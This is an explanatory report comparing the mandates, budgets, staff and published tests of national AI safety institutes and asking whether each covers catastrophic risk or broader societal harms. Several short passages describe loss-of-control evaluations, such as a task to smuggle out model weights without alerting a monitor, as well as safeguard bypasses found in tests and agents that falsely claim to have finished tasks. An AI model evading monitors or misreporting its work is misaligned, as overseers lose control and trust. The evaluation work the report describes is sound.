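# Catastrophic Risk or All AI Harms: What National AI Safety Institutes Should Cover

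## What is an AI safety institute, and what does its mandate settle?

An AI safety institute is a government body whose technical staff study and test advanced artificial intelligence (AI), usually without any power to regulate it. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, when the British government hosted a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Japan followed in February 2024, and more than ten governments now have a similar body. Their names vary and keep changing. The UK's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The US institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a standards agency in the Commerce Department. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, and by November 2026 was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards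 for Super Intelligence.

Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024) compared the British, American and Japanese institutes in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* and found that their designs were much the same. Each is a government body that relies on technical experts and works on the safety of advanced AI, but is not responsible for AI policy as a whole. None has regulatory powers. They do research, work on standards, and cooperate with companies and other governments, and testing is part of all of this work. Their testing differed, however. By late 2024, only the UK institute had published substantial test results, and Japan's planned to draw on tests that others had developed.

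The dispute over AI safety institutes is about their mandates, the written statements of what they are for. A mandate may take the form of a law, an order, a policy paper or a minister's statement. The British government set out its institute's purpose in a policy paper, and the US Commerce Secretary re-established the American institute in 2025. Because neither mandate is set by law, the executive in either country can change it without waiting for the legislature.

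### How an institute tests a model

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do, what it tends to do, or what a determined user can make it do. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the UK government's founding policy paper for its institute, says that evaluations are meant to improve understanding of a system's capabilities, behaviour and safeguards, and that they are not pass/fail tests.

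One of the UK AI Security Institute's evaluations tests how readily models help with crime. Working with other parts of government, staff wrote a set of requests for technical help, such as how to embezzle from an employer without the auditors noticing. They reworded and repeated the requests to build a large collection, then put it to a variety of models. A separate language model sorted the answers into substantial help, unsubstantial help and refusal. A high share of substantial answers suggests that a model complies too readily. In *Our Research Agenda*, the institute acknowledges that the test uses only text, makes one request at a time and measures only compliance. It does not measure whether the answers would help a criminal more than an internet search would. Testers call that extra help "uplift", and the institute plans to measure it by comparing models with people who have only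 a search engine.

Other evaluations take more labour. The institute has built more than 80 automated tests of cyberattack capabilities, with tasks that rise in difficulty to roughly professional level. It found that quick automated tests often underestimate what a model can do, so teams of cyber and AI specialists also probe models by hand.

### Why most institutes advise and cannot regulate

*Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, draws a useful comparison with car safety. The US road-safety agency crashes cars with dummies inside, shares the data with the public and prescribes national standards. An AI safety institute runs the equivalent of crash tests and often publishes what it learns, but it cannot prescribe national standards. The UK government said at the outset that its institute was "not a regulator", would not declare any system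 safe and would not be responsible for decisions to release one.

There are several reasons for this restraint. Araujo and colleagues think that regulatory powers would bring procedural burdens and political complications that a small expert body does better to avoid. The tests are also immature. The UK government acknowledged that evaluations may fail to find the limits of a system's capabilities or to show that its safeguards work, so a licence based on such tests would imply more assurance than they can provide. Outside the European Union, institutes also rely mostly on companies' voluntary agreement to see unreleased models. Government status gives an institute some leverage, since a company that refuses access may invite tougher rules.

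One reason for government to do the testing is that checking whether a model could help build a weapon may require secret knowledge that only authorised officials can handle. Both the UK government and Variengien and Martinet (2024), in *AI Safety Institutes*, make this point.

The European Union is the exception because its AI Office, which has a safety unit that does comparable work, can also demand information from developers and penalise those who break the EU's AI Act. In Britain, a proposed Frontier AI Bill would make evaluations compulsory, but no such law had passed by early 2026, according to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a paper on weaknesses in AI governance.

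The UK institute cannot compel companies to act on its warnings, but its advice can still reach the top of government. On 29 November 2026 it sent Prime Minister Andy Burnham a four-page letter, which Downing Street published the next day. According to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the institute warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody has reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, records that on the day the letter was published, Burnham told a parliamentary committee that humans must always retain control over AI systems.

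### The terms of the dispute

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that matches or exceeds the most capable ones available. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet was a frontier model when it came out in June 2024 but no longer is. A mandate that covers "frontier" models therefore covers a different set of products every few months.

Catastrophic risk is the chance of mass death or of damage on a national scale, usually through weapons, cyberattack or loss of control. For example, a model might guide someone with little training through making a chemical weapon.

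Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. An example would be a system that copies itself onto outside computers and keeps running after its developer tries to shut it down. The UK institute has built 50 tasks to test the skills this would take. In one, the system must smuggle out a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) while completing a legitimate job, without alerting an automated monitor.

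Societal harm is damage that spreads through the ordinary use of AI, such as discrimination, misinformation, consumer injury or job loss. For example, a lender's software might reject applicants from one ethnic group more often than other applicants with the same finances. The damage adds up across thousands of decisions, though no attacker is involved and there may be no single disaster.

### Which models, and which harms

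A mandate sets both a model scope and a harm scope. Model scope is the range of AI systems the mandate covers, from only the most capable to all of them. Harm scope is the range of damage it covers, from only catastrophe to every kind. People often call a mandate narrow or broad, which treats these two choices as a single scale.

The harms an institute covers don't determine which kinds of model it should test. A frontier model can cause societal harm, for example by giving worse advice to women than to men. A specialised program for designing molecules may help someone make a poison even if it is useless at everything else. Older or weaker general models can matter for severe risks too. The AI Security Institute found that two recent open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed frontier models from four to seven months earlier. A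 body concerned only with cyberattacks would therefore have good reason to test them.

The two choices give a grid with four cells, and each has at least a plausible occupant.

| | Mainly severe harms | Many kinds of harm |
|---|---|---|
| **Mainly frontier models** | UK institute since February 2025 | UK institute at its founding in November 2023 |
| **A wide range of AI systems** | US institute in 2026, going by the wording of its mandate | Australia's AI Safety Institute |

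The top right cell of the grid matters most for what follows. In 2023 the UK institute concentrated on the most advanced AI, plus specialised systems with high potential for harm, but its list of harms included biased outputs and discrimination alongside weapons and loss of control. An institute can therefore be "frontier-only" without being "catastrophe-only". When the government shifted the institute's emphasis to security in 2025, it changed which harms the institute focused on but left the range of systems more or less the same.

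Australia's AI Safety Institute is the clearest example of breadth on both counts. It tests models and applications, monitors how AI affects families, communities and businesses, and supports regulators as they respond. Its research on capabilities, however, still concentrates on advanced models. Japan's institute also took on a wider range of harms.

The American placement is the least certain. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes a mandate that covers "commercial SI systems" and does not limit it to frontier systems. "SI" stands for super intelligence, which here means AI. Friesen's *What is Super Intelligence?* (2024, since updated), a NASA explainer, traces the agencies' new vocabulary to an executive order of 29 September 2026. NIST directs the institute's national security evaluations to "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity,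 biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also assigns the institute to look for backdoors in rival countries' systems and to resist foreign regulation that it considers burdensome, and neither task is easy to place on a scale of harms.

Most of the argument is about which harms an institute should cover. *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, from the Federation of American Scientists, and *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role*, from Brookings, call for a US body that concentrates on large-scale or national security dangers from the most capable models. Critics of this approach, as in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, object that excluding bias, discrimination and wider societal harms raises the question of whose concerns the institute serves.

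### What a mandate decides in practice

An institute's mandate shapes whom it hires. The UK institute recruits machine-learning engineers and specialists in its chosen risks, including cybersecurity, biology and the social sciences. Its interim director, Adam Beaumont, was previously chief AI officer at the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. An institute that had to investigate discrimination at work would presumably also want employment lawyers and labour statisticians, and with a fixed budget it would have to hire fewer people of other kinds.

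The staff then build the kinds of tests they know how to build. In October 2026 the company Scale AI, in partnership with the US institute, published DualChem, a benchmark meant to help government agencies judge the risks of AI models in chemistry, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Tests for societal harm can require quite different material. In 2023 the UK government expected that some of that work would have to wait until after a model's release, because it would draw on usage data and incident reports. Pre-release access to models gives the institutes a great advantage in testing for dangerous capabilities, but it is less useful for work that depends on such data.

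Institutes' partners follow the same pattern. In the United States, a taskforce on testing AI for national security brought together experts from the departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. The UK institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre, a defence laboratory and, on crime, the Home Office. Australia's institute also works with an intelligence agency, but its remit ties it to the authorities that apply the country's laws on privacy, consumer protection, online safety, workers' rights and discrimination. The wording of a mandate also matters to companies, because a developer that hands over an unreleased model will want to know what the testers plan to look for and who they will share the results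 with.

Lastly, a mandate sets what people can fairly blame the institute for. The UK institute's original mission was to "minimise surprise" from rapid advances in AI, so if a new model enabled a kind of attack that nobody in government had foreseen, Parliament could reasonably ask the institute why. Parliament could not fairly blame it for the model being on sale, since the institute never had a say in that. In politics, people do not always make this distinction. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes a body on "a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow louder, and its headline is a question about whether the institute is still fit for purpose.

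### The mandate on paper and the mandate in practice

An institute's staff, budget and publications are often a better guide to its purpose than its official wording, which can mislead. The UK's AI Security Institute says its current mission is to give governments "a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI". That sentence names no harms and could cover biased hiring as easily as biological weapons. The institute's research agenda is narrower, giving priority to severe and widespread harm and to threats to national security.

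Resources show how much of a mandate a government means to carry out. Britain's AI Security Institute reports £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and access to leading models before release. The US institute has a longer list of duties but $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British budget and no more than it had in 2024. An Associated Press report carried by ABC News in November 2026 found that the US institute lacked a permanent leader, had stopped publishing its research and had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The institute has not stopped publishing entirely, since later that month it invited public comment on draft guidance about measuring uplift, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). But guidance on how to test does not replace test results, and members of Congress had begun asking in August about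 the missing reports on how safely particular systems performed.

Outsiders may not be able to read the rules. The White House completed a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but had not released it by September, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The US institute has also taken on work that readers would not expect from its list of national security risks. For example, NIST announced an agreement for the institute to support the evaluation of AI that federal agencies buy.

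Britain's AI Security Institute also produces more varied work than the word "security" suggests. Its researchers have published a study in the journal *Science* on how conversational AI persuades people. In June 2026 it released RealityTest, which checks in five languages, in text and in speech, whether an AI system discloses what it is when a user asks.

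## What harms did the first mandates cover in 2023 and 2024?

Britain's institute began as the Foundation Model Taskforce, which had a different job. The government committed £100 million to the taskforce in April 2023 and named it after the large, general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. According to the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce to help UK build and adopt*, the taskforce was to spread these models through the economy and give Britain a "sovereign" capability in them. Ministers planned to spend the money on computing infrastructure and public-service procurement, and expected the first pilots within six months. They also wanted the models to be safe and reliable, largely so that businesses and the public would trust them enough to use them, but the announcement did not list any harms.

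Safety became the main purpose over the summer. In June the government appointed the technology entrepreneur Ian Hogarth as chair, with a global safety summit already planned. In September the body became the Frontier AI Taskforce. In its first progress report (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023), it justified the new name by pointing to "potentially significant frontier risks" and gave two examples. A model that writes software well could increase cyber threats, and a model that is good at biology could increase biological threats. The advisory board included the director of GCHQ, two other national security officials, and a family doctor who could speak about the use of AI in medicine.

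Most of the taskforce's first partners were specialists in cybersecurity or catastrophic risk. The exception was the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit whose two co-founders joined on secondment to develop "social evaluations". In October the taskforce also recruited Rumman Chowdhury, who had led Twitter's team on machine-learning ethics, to work on societal impacts. In its second progress report, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) promised summit demonstrations on misuse, societal harm, loss of human control and unpredictable progress. The taskforce's programme therefore included social harms before the institute existed, but this work was smaller than the security work and began later.

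### The British founding paper

When the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, it kept its safety research. Its other work, finding uses for AI in public services and strengthening British industry, stayed with the science and technology department. The institute's mission was to "minimise surprise".

That mission describes a kind of event but does not specify the harm that might follow. It fits new capabilities better than known harms. A model that unexpectedly proved able to plan a cyberattack would be a surprise, whereas researchers had been documenting biased software for years. Someone who read only the mission statement might have expected a fairly narrow institute.

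The definitions at the back of the paper are far broader. The UK government defined AI safety as "the understanding, prevention, and mitigation of harms from AI". It specified that these harms could be deliberate or accidental, could be physical, psychological, social or economic, and could affect anyone from one individual to the whole world. The definition sets no threshold of severity, so it would cover an unfair loan refusal as well as an engineered pandemic.

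What the institute would actually test depended on a third passage, which set out four areas for its early evaluations:

- **Dual-use capabilities** are abilities that can serve good or bad ends. The government wanted to know whether models could help malicious people with cybercrime, biology, chemistry or acquiring weapons. It also included persuasion and large-scale disinformation campaigns.
- **Societal impacts** covered psychological effects, privacy harms, manipulation, biased outputs and reasoning, systemic discrimination, and effects on democracy and trust in institutions.
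- **System safety and security** meant finding out how well a model's safeguards hold up against people determined to break them.
- **Loss of control** covered a system's ability to deceive its operators, copy itself or adapt when people try to intervene. The institute might also track whether AI could help to build more powerful AI.

Societal impacts therefore had the same formal standing as weapons and loss of control. The paper's examples of possible research also included ways to find bias in training data and reduce the "filter bubble" effects of personalised assistants.

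The commitment was loose, however. Early evaluations would "likely" cover the four areas, and the institute could adjust its activities as the field changed. For societal impacts, the government named several British organisations whose work the institute would build on, including the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. The institute was also to concentrate on research that academia and industry could not or would not do, which gave it a defensible reason to do less on bias, where outside researchers were already active, and more on weapons, where few outsiders had the necessary access.

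### How the Bletchley Declaration accommodated both camps

The European Union and twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration at the November summit. Some participants were most worried about catastrophe and others about harms that AI was already causing. Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, acknowledged the division in a foreword to the institute's founding paper. She wrote that some risks "already manifest as harms to people today" while the existence of others was "more contentious and polarising".

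The declaration dealt with the disagreement by addressing both sets of concerns. It first called for AI that is safe, "human-centric, trustworthy and responsible", and recognised that human rights, fairness, bias and privacy all needed attention. It then said that "particular safety risks" arise at the frontier. In the passage that Araujo and colleagues quote, the signatories named intentional misuse and problems of control as the sources of substantial risk, and said they were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. At the end of the same sentence, they listed disinformation as a risk that frontier systems may amplify.

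The declaration included each camp's concerns without ranking them, but the summit's practical agreements were about frontier models. *AI Safety Institute* (Hogarth, 2024) reported that nine leading companies agreed to let governments test their next models before and after release. Even these agreements did not exclude everyday harms, since the testing was to cover harmful capabilities in areas "such as national security and societal impacts". The declaration left each government to decide how much its own institute would work on each kind of harm.

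### How Washington divided the work

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, two days before the summit opened. It was much broader than the British founding paper because it addressed the whole federal government. It included measures on the safety and security of powerful models, and had separate sections on workers, civil rights, consumers and privacy. It assigned most of these duties to departments already responsible for the subject. The US institute, which the administration announced at NIST that same week, received only part of the agenda.

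Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, had helped to shape the order at the White House. In *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety* (2024), the transcript of an interview at the Washington think tank CSIS, she divided the order into three parts. One encouraged innovation, for example through research money and skilled immigration. Another covered how organisations apply AI, where she noted that existing regulators already had authority over matters such as lending and employment decisions. The third covered the "underlying frontier models" and was the institute's responsibility.

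This division depends more on the model than on the type of harm. Regulators are responsible for a bank's discriminatory software, but the institute would seem to be responsible for bias in a frontier model itself, because that bias could affect every product built on the model. Kelly's account neither required testing for such bias nor ruled it out.

The institute published a strategic vision in May 2024. Kelly described its mission as advancing the science of AI safety, and its work as testing, guidance and research that inform one another. Asked why government should do this, Kelly said the stakes were high and risks to national security and public safety were "a pretty core government function". The institute could also call on other agencies' expertise in these risks. Kelly mentioned the defence and intelligence agencies for cyberattacks, and the departments of Energy, Health and Homeland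 Security for biological risks.

The first draft guidance, published in July 2024, set out seven objectives and 21 recommended practices to help developers prevent deliberate misuse of their models. Its main subjects included cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and synthetic content, such as faked images and recordings of events that never happened. The executive order had separately asked for guidance on techniques for detecting and labelling synthetic content. The American programme was therefore never limited to catastrophic risks, though it left discrimination in lending and hiring to others.

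The order also had one firm requirement for developers, which applied to any company training a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, about ten times as many as the leading models of the time had used. The company would have to tell the government about the model and its safety testing. These reports went to a different part of the Commerce Department, the Bureau of Industry and Security, which had the legal power to demand them. The institute did not limit itself to models above this threshold. Kelly said smaller models such as GPT-4o were also showing new capabilities, and that the institute would follow capabilities and not just size.

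According to Araujo and colleagues, the institute had only around a dozen staff for this work in October 2024, on a budget of $10 million. To extend its reach, it relied on a consortium of 280 outside organisations, including civil society groups and companies in health care and finance. The consortium's first task forces dealt with biosecurity, safeguards, and the use of NIST's existing framework for managing AI risks.

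### What the British institute did with its four areas

The British team built a test for bias before the summit. Staff invented profiles of teenagers with various hobbies, school interests and personalities, then asked a language model to act as each teenager's friend and recommend a career. They changed only the teenager's sex or the parents' occupations, to see whether the advice changed too. For a teenager who liked French and history and had affluent parents, the model recommended becoming a diplomat 93% of the time and a historian 4% of the time. With less affluent parents, the figures were 13% and 74%.

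*AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024), from the UK AI Safety Institute (AISI), explains why the test used careers. The staff wanted a case in which bias could plausibly cost someone money, which many earlier bias tests had not offered. They also repeated an outside study of image generators and found that newer models still produced stereotypes. The institute cautioned that the summit demonstrations were meant to show policymakers the state of the field and were not robust evaluations. Still, the career test shows that a government team could measure a societal harm in a general-purpose model, before release if necessary, with much the same methods it used for other risks.

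The same February 2024 document also revised the institute's priorities for testing models before release. It kept four areas but changed two of them, a year before the institute officially turned to security. The description of misuse now covered chemical and biological capabilities and cyberattacks, and omitted disinformation. "Societal impacts" now meant how much interacting with AI affects people and what tasks they use it for, and its description no longer included bias, discrimination or democracy. The institute said it had set these priorities after talking to industry and academia, and would start with significant and plausible risks for which it or its partners had the expertise.

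| Area | Founding paper, November 2023 | Testing priorities, February 2024 | Published model tests, May to December 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Misuse** | Cybercrime, biology, chemistry, weapons, persuasion, disinformation | Chemistry and biology, cyberattacks | In all three |
| **Societal impacts** | Bias, discrimination, privacy, manipulation, psychological effects, democracy | Effects of interacting with AI, what people use it for | In none |
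| **Safeguards** | Limits of safeguards, system security | Strength of safeguards | In two |
| **Loss of control** | Deception, self-copying, resisting intervention | Self-copying, persuasion and deception, building better AI | Related skills in all three |

The staff changed at about the same time. In February 2024 Hogarth announced that Chris Summerfield, a professor of cognitive neuroscience at Oxford, would lead the work on societal impacts. Chowdhury was leaving after about three months, and Hogarth said the two sides would find other ways to collaborate. Summerfield's team was to include behavioural and social scientists, and the institute planned to focus particularly on psychological effects and on how AI affects what people believe. This programme still addressed societal harm, but its focus differed from the study of discrimination.

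The institute had 23 technical researchers in February 2024 and more than 30 by May, with a target of 50 to 60 by the end of the year. Neither of that year's progress reports breaks these numbers down by subject. Hogarth's main measure of the team's strength was its combined years of experience with frontier AI, which had reached 168 by January. This is a reasonable way to track whether a government can understand advanced models, but it excludes experience in other fields, such as a sociologist's twenty years of studying discrimination.

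Money constrained the British institute less than the American one. The government had promised to fund the institute at the taskforce's 2024–25 level every year for the rest of the decade, provided it could show it still needed the money. Gregory Allen, who interviewed Kelly for CSIS, put the budget at £50 million a year, several times the American figure.

### What the institutes published

The first British test results came out in May 2024 and covered five publicly available language models. Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024) reported that the institute identified the models only by colours such as red and purple. Staff tested the models' cyber, chemical and biological capabilities, their ability to act as autonomous agents, and the strength of their safeguards, which even basic attempts could bypass. The results covered three of the four areas on the February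 list, omitting societal impacts.

UK AISI's *Our fourth progress report* (2024), published on the same day, suggests one reason. It argues that many risks come from the setting in which people use a model rather than from the model itself, so it is also necessary to ask how resilient society is. The institute announced a programme on societal resilience, and in October it invited outside researchers to apply for grants of up to £200,000. Universities and other organisations would therefore do much of the work on wider harms, with funding from the institute.

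The main study of societal impacts that the institute itself published in 2024 was a survey of 1,583 British adults, conducted in March with the polling company Deltapoll, on how human-like a chatbot should be. UK AISI's *Should AI systems behave like people?* reports that 68% wanted a customer-service chatbot to make clear whether it was a machine, and that about 60% thought AI systems should not express emotions. Most also opposed personal relationships with AI, even when these might relieve loneliness. The researchers wanted the public, as well as experts and officials, to help decide what counts as "safe" behaviour, an aim close to the founding paper's broad definition of safety. But the survey measured opinions and did not test any model, so it could not show how often chatbots behave in the ways people disliked or whether anyone came to harm.

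The AI Security Institute lists 23 posts from 2024 on its website. One is the survey, another is the call for grant applications, and a third includes the bias experiments as a case study. Many of the others announce partnerships, software or staff, so the count is a poor measure of how researchers spent their time. The three posts that report test results on leading models are better evidence, and none of them has a section on societal impacts.

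Unpublished work may have been more varied. Oliver Ilott and Jade Leung, then the institute's director and chief technology officer, wrote in *Our First Year* in November 2024 that the institute had built sets of tests for subjects including "the impacts on society". They reported evaluations of 16 models and said the institute could not release all its results because many contained sensitive material. But secrecy does not convincingly explain the gap. Results on biological weapons are far more sensitive than results on biased career advice, so withholding sensitive findings should have made societal impacts more prominent in the published record. A simpler explanation is the priority Ilott and Leung stated, which was to "particularly focus on the gravest of risks".

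The two institutes published their first joint test that same month, on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Before the model's release, they had tested its biological capabilities, cyber capabilities, software and AI development capabilities, and safeguards. *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* reports that, in the American team's tests, the model solved 32.5% of 40 public cybersecurity challenges, slightly fewer than the best comparison model. It solved 36% of the British team's apprentice-level cybersecurity challenges, against 29% for the best comparison model. Both teams could routinely get round the safeguards they tested. The British institute withheld its biology findings.

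The testers also noted that what counts as a harmful request "is often subjective" and that acceptable-use policies differ between jurisdictions, including between the United States and the United Kingdom. This may help explain why joint testing kept to technical capabilities. Two governments can easily agree on whether a model has solved a hacking challenge, but to test for political bias together, they would first have to agree on what an unbiased answer looks like. In December the testers published a second joint evaluation, of OpenAI's o1 model, which covered biology, cyber capabilities, and software and AI development.

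## Why did institutes in Asia and Canada take on a wider range of harms?

By the end of 2024, the British and American institutes were publishing little about leading models except tests of dangerous capabilities. Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Canada and India founded institutes in 2024 or early 2025 that generally gave more attention to bias, misinformation, privacy or deepfakes (convincing fake images and recordings of real people). Some of these institutes have done narrower work than they first planned.

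Most of these institutes are small. According to the budgets below, Britain spends nearly 14 times as much as South Korea. The figures come from *Australia’s government has woken up to the risks of AI* (Weatherall, 2026) and ZDNet Korea's *Major Countries Step Up AI Risk Checks; Korea Has Only Six Safety Evaluators* (Kim Dong-won, 2026), which reports figures that a South Korean lawmaker obtained.

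| Country | Start | Host body | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Japan** | February 2024 | Information-technology Promotion Agency | More than 80 billion won in 2026 (South Korean figure) |
| **Singapore** | May 2024 | Digital Trust Centre | About A$11 million a year |
| **South Korea** | November 2024 | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute | 8.9 billion won in 2026 |
| **Canada** | November 2024 | Federal industry department | About C$50 million over five years |
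| **India** | Announced January 2025 | IndiaAI Mission | Unclear |
| **Australia** | Announced November 2025 | Federal industry department | A$29.4 million over four years |

### Japan's guide for companies

The Japan AI Safety Institute set out its idea of safety in September 2024, in a guide for companies that develop or provide AI systems. The March 2025 version, *Guide to Evaluation Perspectives on AI Safety* (2025), lists six elements of AI safety: a human-centric approach, safety, fairness, privacy, security and transparency. Safety in the narrower sense of preventing injury and damage is only one of the six. The institute cited the British founding paper in its account of societal risks, so the two bodies started from similar definitions.

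The guide covers ten subjects for testing:

- toxic output
- misinformation, disinformation and manipulation
- fairness and inclusion
- high-risk and unintended use
- privacy
- security
- explainability
- robustness
- data quality
- verifiability

Each comes with sample questions. A company might ask an image generator for pictures of engineers and check whether most of them show men, or show a model a photograph of someone's face and ask for their name and address. Weapons and loss of control have no headings of their own, though a request for dangerous information could come under toxic output or high-risk use.

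Japan's institute expects companies to do this testing themselves, usually under the manager responsible for the system. This makes it easier to cover many harms, because the institute can add a subject to the guide without hiring anyone to test for it. The guide is good evidence of what the institute considers a safety problem, but the institute's own staff may not be able to measure everything in it.

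Japan has not narrowed its definition since. The institute revised the guide in July 2026 to account for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with limited supervision, and its summary of the new version still includes fairness and privacy. It also issued a guide to evaluating AI in health care, prepared with an alliance of digital health companies, according to slides from the Japan Research Institute (2026). The safety institute plans to grow from 31 staff to 60 during 2026 and eventually to about 200, so it may be able to do more testing itself.

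### South Korea's long list and small testing team

When South Korea's institute opened, everyday and catastrophic harms had equal standing in the list of risks. According to Asia Business Daily's *Kim Myung-joo, Inaugural Director, "Active International Cooperation"*, the list had three groups: technical failures, including bias and hallucination (in which a model presents something false as fact); loss of control, including self-copying systems and superintelligence; and misuse, ranging from deepfakes to hacking.

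Deepfakes were an early priority. The government had already budgeted for countermeasures in 2025, and the director, Kim Myung-joo, said the institute would run safety evaluations on them. South Korea also committed $1.8 million a year for four years to research on synthetic content through the institute's programme, according to a November 2024 U.S. Department of Commerce fact sheet.

The institute's testing is harder to assess because outsiders could not tell how well most models had done. Between January 2025 and April 2026 it evaluated 42 Korean and foreign models but published little more than their names and the subjects of the tests, according to Lee Na-yeon (2026), in ZDNet Korea's *AI Safety Institute Moves to Publish Model Report Cards*. Industry observers told Lee that one reason for the secrecy was probably discomfort about showing how Korean models compared with foreign ones.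 In June 2026 the director promised to publish almost everything from then on, unless the company concerned refused.

By September 2026 the evaluation team had narrower priorities than the 2024 list. Kim Dong-won found that only six people did technical evaluations. Much like the British institute, they test whether models can help with hacking, provide dangerous biological information or let users get round safeguards. The director said that Britain led the field and South Korea was trying to catch up. The team has only five servers with AI chips, two of them rented, so it has little capacity to test for other harms.

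Some of the wider work continues. Under a June 2026 agreement with OpenAI, the institute will use its own Korean-language data to test for hallucination as well as safety. The science ministry's agreement with Anthropic covers misuse in a Korean context, along with agents and cybersecurity.

The National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, and it took effect in January 2026. The act gave the institute a firmer legal basis but did not settle which harms the institute should study. Article 12 provides for a specialist institute to protect people's lives, bodies and property from AI risks, according to Smart City Korea (2024), a government website. The Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* describes the institute's job under the act as research and analysis of safety risks, along with cooperation. Both descriptions could cover harm from a faulty medical chatbot as well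 as from a cyberweapon.

Another part of the act, Article 32, focuses on the largest models by placing safety duties on systems trained with more than a set amount of computing power. ITIF, a Washington think tank, objected in *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025) that computing power does not reliably predict risk. It wanted legislators to drop the threshold and give the institute a role after systems are in use, which would widen the range of models it covers. Lee Jeong-heon, the lawmaker who obtained the staffing figures, wants a different amendment that would give the institute control of its own budget and hiring, as part of what Lee calls an "AI security" system. The act has not narrowed the institute's remit, but the institute's supporters now use the language of security to argue for more resources.

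### Singapore's tests across languages and cultures

Singapore designated its existing Digital Trust Centre, which had received $37 million in start-up funding in 2022, as its AI safety institute.

The clearest example of Singapore's approach is a red-teaming exercise, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. The government's Infocomm Media Development Authority ran it in late 2024 with Humane Intelligence, a non-profit. According to *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025), this was the first multilingual and multicultural AI safety exercise to focus on the Asia-Pacific region. Partner institutes developed a way to look for harms that depend on language and culture, such as a reply in Malay that repeats a local ethnic stereotype, which a tester in California might not notice. The exercise also produced data for new benchmarks.

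Singapore's institute has since published research on more general problems. In 2026 it worked with South Korea's institute to test whether agents leak sensitive data during routine tasks. The Singapore institute's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* explains that earlier work had paid more attention to deliberate attacks than to ordinary mistakes. Lee reports that agents that did their tasks well did not reliably handle the data safely. Some agents also claimed to have finished a task without running the tools it required.

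The Singapore AI Safety Institute also considers severe risks. Its *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge 2026* notes that the 2026 edition of the Singapore Consensus, an international report on priorities for safety research, examines in detail how to manage autonomous agents. Of the five countries, Singapore has the strongest evidence that its institute covers a wide range of harms in practice, because the institute's staff have led published tests of privacy, fraud and safeguards in many languages.

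### India and Canada: grants and partners

India started considering an institute later. Iyer (2024) reported in *From Safety to Innovation* that the government had begun public consultations on one. Araujo and colleagues noted that participants in the Indian debate focused mainly on AI in health, education and agriculture, while accepting that safety mattered. They suggested that a "second wave" of institutes might give the benefits of AI as much weight as its risks, and that this could appeal to developing countries.

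India's government announced a hub-and-spoke institute in January 2025. A central office within the IndiaAI Mission, the national AI programme, coordinates research by universities and other partners. The mission had already chosen projects on reducing bias, protecting privacy and auditing algorithms, and it later added work on detecting deepfakes. The hub-and-spoke model gives India a wide programme without a large central staff. But much of the programme began before the institute, so it reflects the government's existing interest in responsible AI more than the institute's own choices.

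Canada's institute also depends on outside researchers. CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation that funds scientists at many universities, runs one part of the institute's programme, and the National Research Council carries out projects for the government. The CIFAR projects include one on language models' bias against particular dialects and another on helping courts deal with AI-generated evidence. Neither would fit easily in a programme limited to catastrophic risks.

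The Canadian institute's stated purpose is nevertheless to understand the risks of advanced AI, so it covers a narrower range of models than Japan's. In a 2026 article on what evaluators should publish, it argued for as much transparency as possible, with security exceptions for material such as chemical, biological and cyber test data. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises the argument. Grants for university projects are easier to spread across many harms than a single team of testers, so the range of harms Canada covers may be weak evidence of what its institute would do with an unreleased model.

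### Where Australia falls

Australia's newer institute also plans to cover a broad range of harms. Weatherall reports that its head, the philosopher Kate Conroy, intends to work on harms that already affect Australians, particularly marginalised people, as well as on frontier risks. The institute is meant to test models, support regulators, and shape how AI is developed and governed in Australia's interests.

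The projects that Weatherall describes are closer to frontier research. One, with the non-profit Gradient Institute, examines what can go wrong when AI agents interact without supervision. Another, with the national science agency CSIRO, concerns alignment, or getting AI systems to act in line with people's values and goals. Weatherall doubts that A$29.4 million over four years is enough for everything the institute has taken on, and notes that Britain's 2025 spending review gave its own institute about A$460 million.

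### How the institutes worked together

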